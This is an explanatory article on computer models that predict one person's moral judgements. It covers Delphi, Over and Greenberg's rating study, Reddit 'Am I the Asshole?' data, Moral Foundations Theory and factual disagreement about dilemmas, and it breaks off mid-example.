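# Machine models of one person's moral judgement, and how people disagree on everyday moral cases

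## What does it mean for a machine to learn one person's moral judgements?

A personal model of moral judgement is a computer model that uses one person's answers about some acts to predict how that person will judge others. Psychologists build such models to find out how people make moral judgements. Engineers are also interested in them because software that advises people or acts on their behalf may need to account for its users' disagreements about right and wrong.

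People disagree even about small things. Suppose that Poe borrows money from a friend, Avery, and promises to repay it within 30 days, although Poe knows that 90 days is realistic. In *A Data-Driven Approach To Understanding Your Morality*, Over and Greenberg asked 130 people in the United States to rate this case on a slider from 0.0 (not at all immoral) to 5.0 (extremely immoral). The mean rating was 3.3, and ten people chose 5.0. The lowest rating was 0.0, which one person chose, possibly by accident. The next lowest was 1.2, close to the point on the scale labelled "Unsure, Lean Fine".

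Even leaving aside the doubtful 0.0, a program that gives everybody the same answer must be wrong about the person at 1.2, the ten at 5.0, or both. The mean misses the lenient rater by 2.1 points and each severe one by 1.7, and moving the answer closer to one side moves it further from the other. In general, if two people give ratings a and b, any single number misses at least one of them by |a − b|/2 or more, which here is 1.9 points on a five-point scale. With plain labels no compromise is possible, because if one person answers "wrong" and the other "not wrong", a shared answer is false of one of them. Collecting more ratings would not help, because the error comes from giving one answer to two people who disagree.

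### The basic terms

The loan is a *case*, a short description of an act or choice for someone to judge. It is an *everyday case* because it comes from ordinary life and nobody's survival depends on it. A *verdict* is a person's answer to a case, such as a rating of 5.0, a label like "wrong", or a choice between two options.

A *consideration* is a feature of a case that can count morally, such as Poe's dishonesty or the distress that late repayment may cause Avery. A *weight* is the number that says how strongly a consideration moves one person's verdicts in a model. In a simple model the two combine like this:

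predicted verdict = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is how much of a consideration the case contains, each w is the person's weight on that consideration, and b is a starting value. In an invented example, the loan scores 7 out of 10 for dishonesty and 2 for emotional pain, and b is 0.5. For someone with a weight of 0.5 on dishonesty and 0.3 on emotional pain, the model predicts a verdict of 4.6. For someone with a weight of only 0.1 on dishonesty and the same weight on emotional pain, it predicts 1.8. So the model can reproduce a sharp disagreement about the loan while using the same facts for both people.

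A *personal model* predicts one particular person's verdicts, so its target would be 1.2 for the lenient rater and 5.0 for a severe one. A *crowd model* uses the average or majority verdict as its prediction for every person, which for the loan means 3.3 for all 130 people.

Researchers test either kind of model on *held-out cases*, which the person has judged but which were not used to fit the model. If someone rates 130 cases, a researcher might fit the model to 100 of them and compare its predictions for the other 30 with the person's ratings. A model with enough adjustable weights could otherwise score well just by reproducing the ratings it was fitted to.

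For ratings, the usual measure of success is *R²*, the share of the variation in a person's ratings that the model's predictions account for:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is a rating the person gave, ŷ is the model's prediction of it, and ȳ is the person's average rating. If someone rates four held-out cases 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the model predicts 2, 2, 3 and 5, the squared errors add up to 2, the squared distances from the average of 3 add up to 10, and R² is 0.8. A model that always guessed the person's average would score 0, so knowing only how harshly someone judges on average doesn't raise the score above 0. A model that does worse than that guess on held-out cases scores below 0.

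Over and Greenberg fitted a separate model to each of 359 participants, who had each rated about 130 cases, and held back some of each person's ratings for testing. The median R² was 0.47, so for a typical participant a short list of weights explained nearly half of the variation in the ratings. The mean was lower, at 0.38, which suggests that the method worked much worse for some people. When verdicts are labels or choices, researchers usually instead report accuracy, the percentage of verdicts that the model gets right.

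### Predicting, describing and finding out what is right

"Learning someone's moral judgements" can refer to three different aims, which are easy to confuse. The first is to predict what the person will say about the next case. The second is to describe what the person values, so that the model explains their verdicts. The third, the traditional aim of ethics, is to find out what is right, such as whether Poe really wronged Avery and how badly.

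A model can predict a person's judgements without identifying what the person values. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) gives an example. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, and a deontologist, who judges them by duties and prohibitions, would probably both rank killing four people as worse than killing one. Yet the deontologist would call both acts wrong, while the utilitarian would find killing the one acceptable. A model given only the ranking could predict both people perfectly without being able to tell them apart. The same can happen with the loan. One person may rate it 4 because Poe lied, and another because Avery will be short of money for two months. Their ratings will differ when a case includes the lie but not the shortage.

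The weights in a model may not show what a person cares about. In Over and Greenberg's study, more people had a positive weight on dishonesty than on any other consideration, but 14% of participants had a weight of zero on it. Over and Greenberg warn against concluding that these people don't care about honesty. Considerations overlap. Deceiving a friend is usually disloyal as well as dishonest, so a model can use a weight on loyalty to predict verdicts that it could also have predicted with a weight on dishonesty. There is a separate dispute about what must lie behind a person's verdicts for a description of their values to be true.

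Some researchers hope to build a model that both predicts a person's choices and describes how the person makes them. One such project, listed by the John Templeton Foundation, combines people's choices in hundreds of naturalistic dilemmas with values questionnaires and guided audio journals. The questionnaires and journals make sense because choices alone can fit several explanations of how a person decides.

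A model can predict a person's moral judgements accurately even when those judgements are wrong. People judge in haste, misread cases and carry prejudices they would disown if they noticed them. A perfect model of one person would reproduce all of this, because otherwise it would get some of that person's verdicts wrong. Over and Greenberg, who turned their method into a free online tool, hope that users will reflect on whether they endorse the principles the tool attributes to them. Such reflection would be pointless if the fitted weights already settled what the user ought to think.

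### Delphi and the single answer

Much of the recent discussion goes back to Delphi, a crowd model presented in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021). Delphi was a language model that took a short description of a situation and returned a moral verdict in a few words. It judged "mowing the lawn late at night" to be rude, but okay when the phrase "if you live in the middle of nowhere" was added.

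Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on their Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million judgements from five existing datasets. Social Chemistry was by far the largest source. Its makers took everyday situations from Reddit forums, an advice column and a collection of short stories, and had crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) write rules of thumb about them, such as that it is rude to run a blender at 5am. The other four datasets supplied clear-cut examples of right and wrong conduct, stories with a moral and an immoral version, social media posts that might offend, and pairs of actions to compare.

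In October 2021 Jiang and colleagues reported that their model, Delphi, reached an accuracy of up to 92.1%, as judged by human evaluators. GPT-3, a general-purpose language model of the time, reached 52.3% without examples and 83.9% after extensive work on the prompt. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the later journal version by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, was accepted by *Nature Machine Intelligence* in December 2024. It reports 92.8% agreement between Delphi and crowdworkers' labels on held-out examples, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. Language models have since advanced by several generations, so these comparisons are out of date. What the percentages measured still matters, because the same kind of score is easy to mistake for agreement with each individual.

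In the human evaluation, three crowdworkers judged whether each of Delphi's answers was plausible, and the majority decided. An answer that one of them rejected therefore counted as much as one that all three accepted. Delphi also sorted situations into good, bad and "discretionary", meaning up to the individual. Its accuracy was 93.5% when Jiang and colleagues merged good with discretionary, and 80.4% when they kept all three apart. They attribute the drop to the blurred boundary between good and discretionary (eating an apple could be either), which seems fair. But the cases near that boundary matter most to a reader interested in personal differences, and the 93.5% figure is least informative about them because it ignores the distinction.

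The choice of material probably helped as well. The makers of ETHICS, one of the five datasets, deliberately selected situations that would not divide people. For Delphi, Jiang and colleagues took inspiration from the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 he proposed collecting many people's judgements and looking for shared patterns, which leaves out the personal idiosyncrasies that a model of one person has to learn.

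Delphi's published answer to "cleaning a toilet bowl with a national flag" is "It's indefensible." Over's *Understanding Moral Disagreement Through Data* describes a similar case, in which Poe, an American, cuts up an unwanted American flag and cleans the bathroom with the pieces. Over invites readers to notice how much their immediate reaction, whichever it is, feels like a report of fact. In his study with Greenberg, most cases received the lowest possible rating from at least one person and the highest from another. Many people may well agree with Delphi about the flag, but its answer doesn't show how many would say something else.

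Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) published the fullest early criticism in *A Word on Machine Ethics*. They accepted that a well-fitted model might give roughly the same answers as a poll of the people who supplied its data. But they argued that it could only mimic those people, because ethics develops through open-ended debate and dissent, which an average of existing opinions cannot replace. They also objected to the label "descriptive". Someone who describes a population should expect conflicting judgements in it, but Delphi returned one verdict per situation, and a verdict such as "it's wrong" tells people what they ought to do.

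Jiang and colleagues say they designed Delphi to predict judgements, not to prescribe a moral truth, and that it is not ready to guide anyone's daily decisions. They also cite evidence from anthropology, law and psychology that people's moral systems have much in common. This supports using a crowd model where people agree, but it doesn't help someone who disagrees with the majority. Talat and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument about wording, although a personal model could avoid the problem. Its output could be "You would probably rate this 4", which is a forecast that the person can check, rather than "It's wrong", which is a claim about the act.

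Jiang and colleagues named the difference between universal and personal values as an open question in their first paper. When they later trained an improved version on queries from the public, they kept conflicting labels from different crowdworkers in the training data, but the system still gave one answer per query.

One possible fix is to predict the whole distribution of verdicts. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) provides 1,618 real dilemmas from an online advice forum, each with a distribution of human verdicts and the reasons people gave. A model that predicts such a distribution shows the disagreement, but doesn't identify who holds which view. If we know that 30% of people would condemn Poe, we still don't know whether a given reader would.

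### Everyday cases and life-and-death cases

Much research on individual moral judgement uses cases far removed from everyday ones such as an overdue loan. In the best-known trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In studies of medical triage, participants say who should get a scarce kidney, and in studies of self-driving cars, they say whom a car should spare when it cannot spare everyone. These cases are short and their facts are stipulated, so participants don't have to consider whether the trolley might stop.

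In *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) grant that invented cases let researchers vary one feature at a time to see what changes, but they object that psychologists have too often chosen extreme or unusual ones. They describe everyday dilemmas as common, mostly mild, and about one's own conduct towards friends, relatives and colleagues. They analysed 369,161 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and strangers judge it. Family matters made up the largest group of situations, followed by the office and weddings. Reddit's users are younger than the general population, and the forum's question may attract judgements of character as much as of acts. However, a follow-up with 510 people chosen to mirror the US census found similar dilemmas.

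Most of these cases are about what people who know each other owe one another. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* found that 44.2% of posts involved doing something the other person in a relationship disapproved of, 24.0% involved failing to do something the other person wanted or expected, and 9.0% involved broken promises. Unmet expectations were more common between people who are close, while rudeness and breaches of public convention were more common between people who are not. Trolley problems about anonymous strangers don't involve relationships, so a model can't learn from them how much weight someone gives to a friendship.

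Small details can also change the judgement in everyday cases. In Delphi's published outputs, ignoring the boss's phone call during working hours is wrong, but doing so while in a meeting is okay. A real situation contains dozens of such details, and a written case leaves most of them out. Talat and colleagues criticised Delphi's short snippets for this, citing an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than when reading about them.

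Readers fill in a case's missing details differently. They may make different assumptions about whether Poe means to pay eventually, whether Poe has done this before, or whether Avery could easily spare the money. Two people with the same values may therefore rate the loan differently. A model with fixed scores for each case cannot represent this. Over and Greenberg had two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, score every case on every consideration, with a human deciding where the two differed by more than a little. They used the same scores for all participants. If a participant pictured a Poe who always pays late, the effect on the rating could only appear as error or as a distorted weight.

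## How much do people disagree about everyday moral cases?

People disagree a good deal about everyday moral cases, at least the ones researchers have chosen to study. It is harder to say how much of this disagreement a personal model could learn, because most published figures count both consistent differences between people and accidental ratings. A model can learn from Ann's answers that she always judges lies more harshly than Ben does, but it can't learn anything useful from a harsh rating she gave by accident.

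### Ratings in one American study

The late loan had a mean rating of 3.3 out of 5.0. Another case in the same study had the same mean but a very different spread. In it, a car kills Poe's dog in front of the house, and Poe, who has heard that dog meat is delicious, cooks the body and eats it for dinner. Over reports that the two most common ratings among the 118 people who judged this case were the two ends of the scale, with 26% choosing 5.0 and 8% choosing 0.0. For the loan, only 11 of 130 people chose either end. A crowd model that predicts the mean would give 3.3 for both cases, although that is far from the two most common ratings for the dog case.

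Milder cases divided people too. In one, Poe often has secret sexual fantasies about a platonic friend. Of the 144 people who rated it, 15% found it completely fine, 5% gave it the highest rating, and 37.5% rated it in the upper half of the scale.

The standard deviation puts a number on such spreads. It is the square root of the average squared distance between the ratings and their mean, so it is 0 when everybody gives the same rating. Across the study's cases it averaged about 1.2 points. Over compares this with the figure for answers spread evenly along the scale, which is about 1.46. The slider moved in steps of 0.05, giving 101 possible ratings, so the calculation is:

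0.05 × √((101² − 1) / 12) ≈ 1.46

Over correctly concludes that many cases showed almost as much disagreement as a random spread of answers, but people can disagree more than that. If half of them chose 0.0 and half chose 5.0, every rating would be 2.5 points from the mean and the standard deviation would be 2.5. The observed standard deviation of 1.2 is a little under half of that. It means that two randomly chosen raters typically differ by about 1.7 points (√2 × 1.2), on a scale where 3 means "Unethical" and 5 means "Extremely Unethical".

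Over also found that in 77% of the cases at least one person chose 0.0 and at least one chose 5.0, but this is weak evidence of sincere disagreement. The 359 participants each rated about 130 of the 323 cases, so an average case had around 144 ratings, and one rating at each end of the scale is enough to put a case in the 77%. As Over and Greenberg acknowledge, people misclick, misread cases and mistake the direction of the scale. If one rating in a hundred landed by accident on the end of the scale that nobody meant to choose, the chance of at least one such accident among 144 ratings would be 1 − 0.99¹⁴⁴, or about 76%. If every case also had a few sincere ratings at the other end, these accidents would produce a figure close to 77%. The true accident rate is unknown, and Over and Greenberg rightly warn against assuming that every outlier is a mistake.

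The standard deviation is much less sensitive to such slips. In a case with 130 ratings, a mean of 3.3 and a standard deviation of 1.2, removing one stray 0.0 would lower the standard deviation by only about 0.03. Over also reports that 26% of all ratings were at the ends of the scale, 18% at 5.0 and 8% at 0.0. Accidents at the rate imagined above could not account for that many. But the ratings of 5.0 don't necessarily show disagreement, because many of them may come from cases that nearly everyone condemned.

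The average spread also depends on the choice of cases. Over and Greenberg wrote theirs for the study, and each describes something that some people might consider immoral. Some, such as the eaten dog, are uncommon. The average spread would probably have been smaller if they had included more cases of plain kindness or plain cruelty. They recruited their participants, all from the United States, through Positly, an online service (Over and Greenberg, 2025, *How To Understand Your Morality, Using Data*). The 1.2 therefore describes how one group of Americans judged one set of cases, and the figure could differ for other people or other cases.

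### Verdicts on real situations

People who post on Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" supply the cases themselves. Yudkin and colleagues assembled a dataset of 11 million comments, written between April 2018 and July 2021, on 369,161 posts. Trouble between relatives, friends and partners dominates the forum, but people also often asked whether they had overreacted to something (35.7% of posts), hurt someone by accident (22.9%) or been rude (21.2%). In 14.3% of posts the writer had told someone a potentially hurtful truth, and in 12.7% the possible wrong was a feeling that nobody else knew about. A post could fall under several of these types.

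Commenters mostly use four standard verdicts: the writer is in the wrong, the writer is not, everyone is, or nobody is. For each post, Yudkin and colleagues calculated the share of verdicts that blamed the writer, alone or along with everyone else, giving more weight to upvoted comments. The average share was 31%, so commenters usually did not blame the writer.

Commenters assigned the most blame for cheating someone in a cooperative or trusting situation (45.3% on average), followed by lying (43.2%) and passing judgement on other people (42.7%). Intentional harm drew less blame (39.2%), though Yudkin and colleagues point out that the worst harms probably never reach the forum. Commenters were most lenient about failing to do something that another person in a relationship wanted or expected (23.6%), so most strangers would probably side with someone who worries about having said no to a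 relative.

These averages measure how harsh commenters are, but they are a poor guide to how much commenters disagree with each other. An average of 31% could mean that commenters unanimously blamed the writers of 31% of the posts and excused the rest, so that two people commenting on the same post would never disagree about blame. Or every post could have split 31 to 69, and then two randomly chosen verdicts on a post would conflict 43% of the time (2 × 0.31 × 0.69). The actual rate of disagreement must lie between these extremes. Yudkin and colleagues class some posts as controversial, meaning that between one third and two thirds of the weighted verdicts blamed the writer. Two random verdicts on such a post conflict between 44% and 50% of the time.

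The forum may also understate disagreement. People can often read earlier comments before they write or upvote one, and this may draw them towards the leading verdict. Yudkin and colleagues got almost the same results when they counted comments without upvotes (the two measures correlated at 0.96), but commenters could still have influenced one another.

People outside the forum provide a better check. Yudkin and colleagues had 1,227 online workers judge 5,090 of the posts, with about three workers to a post, and the workers' verdicts correlated with Reddit's at 0.59. Three people give only a rough idea of what a larger group would say, so the two populations may agree more closely than this suggests. But Yudkin and colleagues chose equal numbers of condemned, excused and controversial posts, and including so many clear verdicts in both directions tends to raise a correlation.

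About 44% of Reddit's users are between 18 and 29 and the forum is in English, so these data leave out many people. Yudkin and colleagues caution that people in more collectivist societies may see such dilemmas differently. Readers also hear only the poster's side of each story. People who feel no doubt about what they did have little reason to ask, so the forum probably attracts cases that are more divisive than ordinary conduct. The follow-up with 510 people who mirrored the US census eases some of these worries. Across the 29 types of dilemma, those that Reddit users condemned most also tended to be rated most wrong by people judging the census-matched group's stories, with a correlation of 0.68. That supports general claims about lying or rudeness, but it doesn't show how much individuals disagree about a particular lie.

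### Choosing what to do

People also disagree when they have to choose between two courses of action. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) collected human answers for a test of fairness in language models, using 100 cases adapted from DailyDilemmas, a collection of everyday dilemmas with two options each. In one, a teacher has seen a colleague and close friend bullying students, and must either report it or stay silent. Three annotators chose an option for every case, first from the description alone and then after reading a bad consequence of each option.

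Before reading the consequences, any two annotators made the same choice about 66% of the time. Two people tossing coins would match about half the time, so researchers usually report a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.66 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose only to 0.36 after the annotators had read the consequences.

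The same three people also marked which option was better for a particular person in the story, such as the bullying friend, regardless of what was right. Their kappa on that question was 0.92, so careless reading is an unlikely explanation for their low agreement on what to do. They understood the cases well enough to agree on which option was better for that person, but disagreed about whether that should decide what to do. Shafiei and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the moral ambiguity of the cases. Three annotators are too few to show how the public would divide.

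### Comparing countries

Yazdanpanah, Soltani and colleagues (2021) gave 25 university-educated staff at two Tehran hospitals a Farsi version of 150 short everyday stories from an earlier American study. In one story, the narrator lends money to a friend, a struggling musician. A panel of psychiatrists judged only four of the 150 stories incompatible with Iranian culture. The study did not measure whether disagreement grows when the judges come from different cultures, although its title, *Iranian and American Moral Judgments for Everyday Dilemmas Are Mostly Similar*, seems to suggest that it does not.

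Participants rated the stories on 13 questions, including how morally appropriate the conduct was, whether it was illegal, whether it harmed others and how much emotion it stirred. Yazdanpanah and colleagues used factor analysis to find groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. They found the same three groups as the American study, which they call norm violation, intention and social affect. Only the question about how social a story was did not fit any group, possibly because the Farsi word was unclear.

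So Iranians and Americans linked the questions in similar ways. In both countries, for instance, raters tended to find acts morally inappropriate if they also saw them as illegal or as breaking social norms. But they may still have given different verdicts. If every Iranian had rated every story two points more harshly than the Americans did, the correlations between the questions would have been the same, and so would the three groups. We also can't tell from the study how much the Iranians disagreed with one another. Yazdanpanah and colleagues note that their sample, 25 people from two workplaces, does not represent Iran.

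### Separating the parts of a rating

To find out how much of the disagreement a personal model could learn, it helps to split each rating into parts:

rating = overall mean + case effect + person effect + person-by-case effect + error

The overall mean is the average of everyone's ratings of every case. The case effect is how much worse or better people on average judge this case than the average case. The person effect is how much harsher or milder this person is than others across all cases. The person-by-case effect is the part of the rating specific to this person's view of this case, which would appear again if the person judged the case again. *Person-by-case disagreement* is the spread of these effects. Error is everything that would not recur, such as the effect of a misclick or a passing mood.

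In an invented example, Ann and Ben rate three cases: breaking a promise to a friend, skipping a cousin's wedding, and lying about being busy.

| | Broken promise | Skipped wedding | Lie | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2.67 |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2.67 |
| Average | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.67 |

Ann and Ben have the same average, so neither is harsher and both person effects are 0. The case effects are +1.33 for the broken promise and −0.67 for each of the other two. Added to the overall average, these effects predict ratings of 4, 2 and 2 for both people. The remainders are 0, −1 and +1 for Ann, and 0, +1 and −1 for Ben. If we assume neither made a mistake, all of their disagreement is person-by-case. Ann minds the lie more and Ben minds the missed wedding more, and a personal model would have to learn this difference.

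Now suppose that Cara rates the three cases 5, 2 and 4. Each rating is one point higher than Ann's, so the order of the cases and the gaps between them are the same. Her disagreement with Ann is entirely a person effect, and it may not be moral. Cara could think the acts are worse, or she could use higher numbers for the same opinion. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, a study of how people rate strangers, treated only the interaction between rater and target as evidence of personal taste, because differences in people's average ratings might likewise come from how they use the scale.

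If each person rates each case only once, we can't tell person-by-case disagreement from error. Ann's rating of the wedding is one point below what the other parts predict. Perhaps she really doesn't mind people skipping weddings, or perhaps she misread the case. The −1 is the sum of her disagreement and her error, and we don't know the size of either. Adding more raters would improve the estimate of the case effect, but it wouldn't separate disagreement from error, since each new person brings a new view and a new error.

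If Ann rates the cases again some weeks later, her difference from Ben looks real if she gives 4, 1 and 3, but may have been noise if she gives 4, 3 and 1. When many people rate the same cases twice, and their errors on the two occasions are independent, the error variance (the square of the errors' standard deviation) is half the average squared difference between a person's first and second ratings. Researchers can subtract this variance to see how much person-by-case disagreement remains. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* used repeated ratings of images in this way to separate what viewers share from what is particular to each.

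The average standard deviation of 1.2 in Over and Greenberg's study corresponds to a variance of 1.44. Within a single case the case effect is the same for everyone, so this variance is made up of person effects, person-by-case effects and error. Even an excellent personal model could do little better than the crowd if most of the variance were error, but it would have a great deal to learn if most were person-by-case effects.

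No one seems to have published an estimate of these shares for verdicts on everyday acts. The closest is probably *A variance component analysis of the moral circle*, which asked 836 people in the Netherlands, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia how much moral concern various humans, animals and other entities deserve. The entity, the judge and the interaction between them each explained a substantial share of the variation. Ratings of everyday acts plausibly also contain a sizeable personal part, but the shares could be quite different, because judging how badly Poe treated Avery is not the same as deciding how much concern an animal deserves.

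### The crowd average as a baseline

The decomposition also gives the right standard for a personal model. The simplest baseline is the crowd average for a case, which contains the overall mean and the case effect and needs no ratings from the person. A slightly better baseline adds the person effect, shifting the crowd's answers up for a harsh judge and down for a mild one, and needs only a few of the person's ratings. A personal model is worth using if it beats both baselines on held-out cases, because only then has it learned something about how the person's difference from the crowd varies from case to case.

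The crowd average must leave out the person whose verdicts it is supposed to predict. In the example, Ann's own ratings make up half of each average, and the averages of 4, 2 and 2 give an R² of 0.57 for her. Without her, the crowd is just Ben, whose ratings predict hers badly, and R² falls to −0.71. With more than a hundred raters per case, leaving one person out changes the average very little, but in a small study, failing to do so could make the crowd seem a much better predictor than it is.

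Over and Greenberg's median R² of 0.47 does not show whether their personal models clear this bar, because some of the variation in a person's ratings is easy to predict without knowing much about that person. In their study, a grandparent who tells a gap-toothed grandchild that they have the most beautiful smile in the world got an average rating of about 0, and a year-long affair with repeated lies to a spouse got about 5. Predicting that difference raises a personal model's R², but a crowd model would predict it too.

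Whether the personal models beat the crowd average, shifted for each person's harshness, depends on how much the average ratings differ between cases. As a rough calculation, suppose those averages had a standard deviation of 1.2, the same as the typical spread within a case. The shifted crowd average would then reach an R² of about 0.5 or more for a typical participant, because differences between cases would account for at least half of the variation in that person's ratings, and the personal models would be no better. If the standard deviation were only 0.8, the same baseline might reach little more than 0.31, and the personal models would be clearly better. Over and Greenberg have made their anonymised data public, so other researchers could run the comparison.

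## Why do people judge the same case differently?

Suppose Ann rates Poe's late loan at 4.5 and Ben rates it at 1.5, and neither made a mistake. Ann may put more weight on honesty. Or they may weigh honesty and harm the same way, but Ann pictures Avery falling behind on the rent while Ben pictures someone who will hardly miss the money. Their religion, politics or temperament may help explain either difference. A personal model has to learn something different depending on the explanation, and a model built on the wrong one can fit a person's past ratings but still mispredict the next case.

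### Different weights on the same considerations

Moral Foundations Theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others, is the best-known account of how people weigh considerations differently. According to the theory, people reach moral verdicts through fast intuitions that evolved because they helped our ancestors protect children, cooperate, hold groups together and avoid disease. The original version has five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (or purity). Everyone is born ready to respond to all five, but upbringing, experience and culture affect how much each one counts. Later versions added liberty and split fairness into equality and proportionality (reward according to merit). In the weighted sum from the first section, the foundations are the x's, which everyone shares, and people differ in their w's.

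The theory's most famous claim is that liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives rely on all five foundations about equally. Most of the evidence comes from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. It asks people how relevant general concerns, such as whether someone was harmed, are to their moral thinking, and how far they agree with general statements on topics such as respect for authority. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, a study of 375 people, liberals scored an average of 3.7 for care and fairness and 1.8 for the other three foundations, while conservatives scored 3.2 and 2.9.

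The pattern is well established. Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues (2021), in *Moral foundations and political orientation*, combined 89 samples with data from nearly 193,000 visitors to the research website YourMorals.org and found the expected differences. But Young (2021) explains in *Do liberals and conservatives really have different moral foundations?* that the effects were about twice as large among the website's visitors as in the independent samples, probably because people with a strong interest in the subject chose to take part. The pattern also varied between groups. Conservative women valued care about as much as liberal women did, and among Black Americans conservatism was only very weakly linked to valuing authority and sanctity.

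But a personal model has to predict verdicts on cases, and people's verdicts may not match the principles they describe. Blumenau and Lauderdale (2025) point out in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations* that, under the theory, moral intuitions are largely hidden from the people who have them, yet the questionnaire relies on those people to report them. The items are also vague. When asked about disrespect for authority, one person may think of a child being rude to a parent and another of a soldier disobeying an order.

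Blumenau and Lauderdale therefore replaced the questionnaire with 74 short cases, each describing a violation of one foundation that could plausibly happen in everyday life. About 4,000 people in the United Kingdom and the United States each saw six pairs and said which act was worse, or that the two were about the same. In one pair, a man lies about how many days he has taken off work, and another punishes his dog by leaving it out in the rain. Blumenau and Lauderdale used these choices to estimate how severe each political group considered each act. The estimates for left and right correlated at 0.94 in the United Kingdom and 0.91 in the United States. Even between strong liberals and strong conservatives in the United States, the correlation was 0.82. When another group of Americans compared items from the questionnaire in the same way, the correlation between left and right was only 0.37.

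These results are good evidence that someone's politics is a poor guide to how they will rank everyday wrongs, but they don't show that individuals agree. If half of the liberals and half of the conservatives judged like Ann, and the rest judged like Ben, the two groups would have identical averages and a correlation of 1, but Ann and Ben would still disagree. The cases also exclude overtly political content by design, so the groups might differ more on political cases, such as one involving a flag.

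Over did find political differences in weights estimated from verdicts on concrete cases. When he used seven foundations to predict each participant's ratings, higher weights on care, equality and liberty were associated with progressive politics, and higher weights on the other four with conservatism. This is compatible with Blumenau and Lauderdale's result because two groups with somewhat different weights can still rank most acts in the same order, since some acts are much worse than others on almost anyone's weights. In moral dilemmas, politics seems to affect only some weights. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review, describes three studies in which liberals responded more strongly than conservatives to an act's consequences, but the two groups did not differ in how strongly they responded to moral rules.

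The foundations may also be too coarse for a personal model. In Blumenau and Lauderdale's data, the foundation an act violated accounted for only 31% of the variation in severity in the United States and 38% in the United Kingdom. A model given only the five foundation labels would therefore miss most of the differences in severity between acts.

Finer considerations can separate people more sharply, as Over shows with the case of the eaten dog. Of the 118 people who judged it, 45 had positive weights on both impurity and social taboos, and their mean rating was 4.2. Another 15 had zero weight on both, and their mean rating was 1.5. These 15 gave half of all the 0.0 ratings. The comparison probably makes the method look slightly better than it is, because a participant's weights may partly reflect their rating of the dog case itself. Still, one rating out of about 130 is unlikely to explain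 a gap of 2.7 points.

All of this assumes that people who disagree recognise the same considerations. Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021), in *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions*, tested this with policy questions, not everyday cases. In the American part of the study, 568 people answered questions from a set of 98, such as whether they favoured the death penalty for murder. They ticked the arguments that applied to their own answer from a list covering harm, fairness, liberty, violence and four other concerns. Then they ticked the arguments they expected someone with the opposite answer to choose.

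For each opinion, Vartanova and colleagues calculated what share of the people who held it, and of the people who rejected it, ticked each kind of argument. They compared the two sets of shares using a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. Because the samples were small, even two groups in perfect agreement would be expected to score only about 0.85 in the United States.

| | Observed agreement | Expected under perfect agreement |
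|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| United Kingdom | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Israel | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Brazil | 0.53 | 0.72 |

In the United States and the United Kingdom, supporters and opponents of the death penalty largely know which arguments the other side relies on. Agreement was weaker in Israel and Brazil. The lists may have helped, since participants could recognise arguments they would never have thought of themselves.

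Vartanova and colleagues conclude that people disagree about which justifications matter most. If that is right, and also holds for everyday cases, researchers can score every case once, using the same scores for everyone, and a personal model only has to learn how much weight each person gives each justification. But the study didn't measure these weights, and its results fit another explanation equally well. Two people can agree that saving lives would be a reason for the death penalty, and give it the same weight, but disagree about whether the death penalty saves lives.

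### Different pictures of the facts

A disagreement is factual if it would disappear once both people believed the same things about the case, and evaluative if it would remain. Researchers who write moral dilemmas usually try to rule out factual disagreement by stating what will happen, but readers don't seem to accept the stated outcome.

Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, gave 84 people 18 life-and-death dilemmas in which killing one person would save five. The descriptions said these outcomes "will" happen. Participants chose the option they thought was morally better, then estimated how likely each outcome was. In only 13.6% of their answers, participants gave the five a 100% chance of survival if the one were killed. Estimates varied between dilemmas. When participants could divert a trolley by pulling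 a switch, they gave the five an 83.6% chance of survival on average, and 55% chose to pull it. When they had to push someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley, the average estimate was 68.5%, and 24% chose to push.

Participants who thought that killing would probably save the five, or that the five would probably die otherwise, were more likely to choose killing. They might have adjusted their estimates afterwards to justify their choices. To check this, Shou and colleagues repeated four of the dilemmas with a third option that was clearly better than the other two, so participants didn't have to choose between the original options and defend that choice. The estimates didn't change significantly.

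In a second study, with 272 people, Shou and colleagues replaced "will" with "100% chance" for about half of the participants. The share who would throw an injured person out of a sinking lifeboat to save the others rose from 71% to 81%, and the share who would push someone off the footbridge rose from 36% to 43%. This is stronger evidence that beliefs about outcomes affect verdicts, although seeing a number might also encourage people to think about totals. *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* (Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies with 968 people, in which participants also replaced the stated outcomes with their own estimates, even when told explicitly what an action would lead to. These estimates influenced their moral judgements.

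Both papers are about artificial dilemmas. Everyday cases probably leave more room for factual disagreement, because they usually don't state the outcomes at all.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. The evening before a wedding, a friend asks Sam whether her speech is good. Sam finds it dull but says that it's wonderful. Dev and Ella both judge Sam on a scale from 0 to 5 and call anything above 2.5 wrong. They also have identical weights:

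verdict = 0.2 × dishonesty + 0.5 × expected harm

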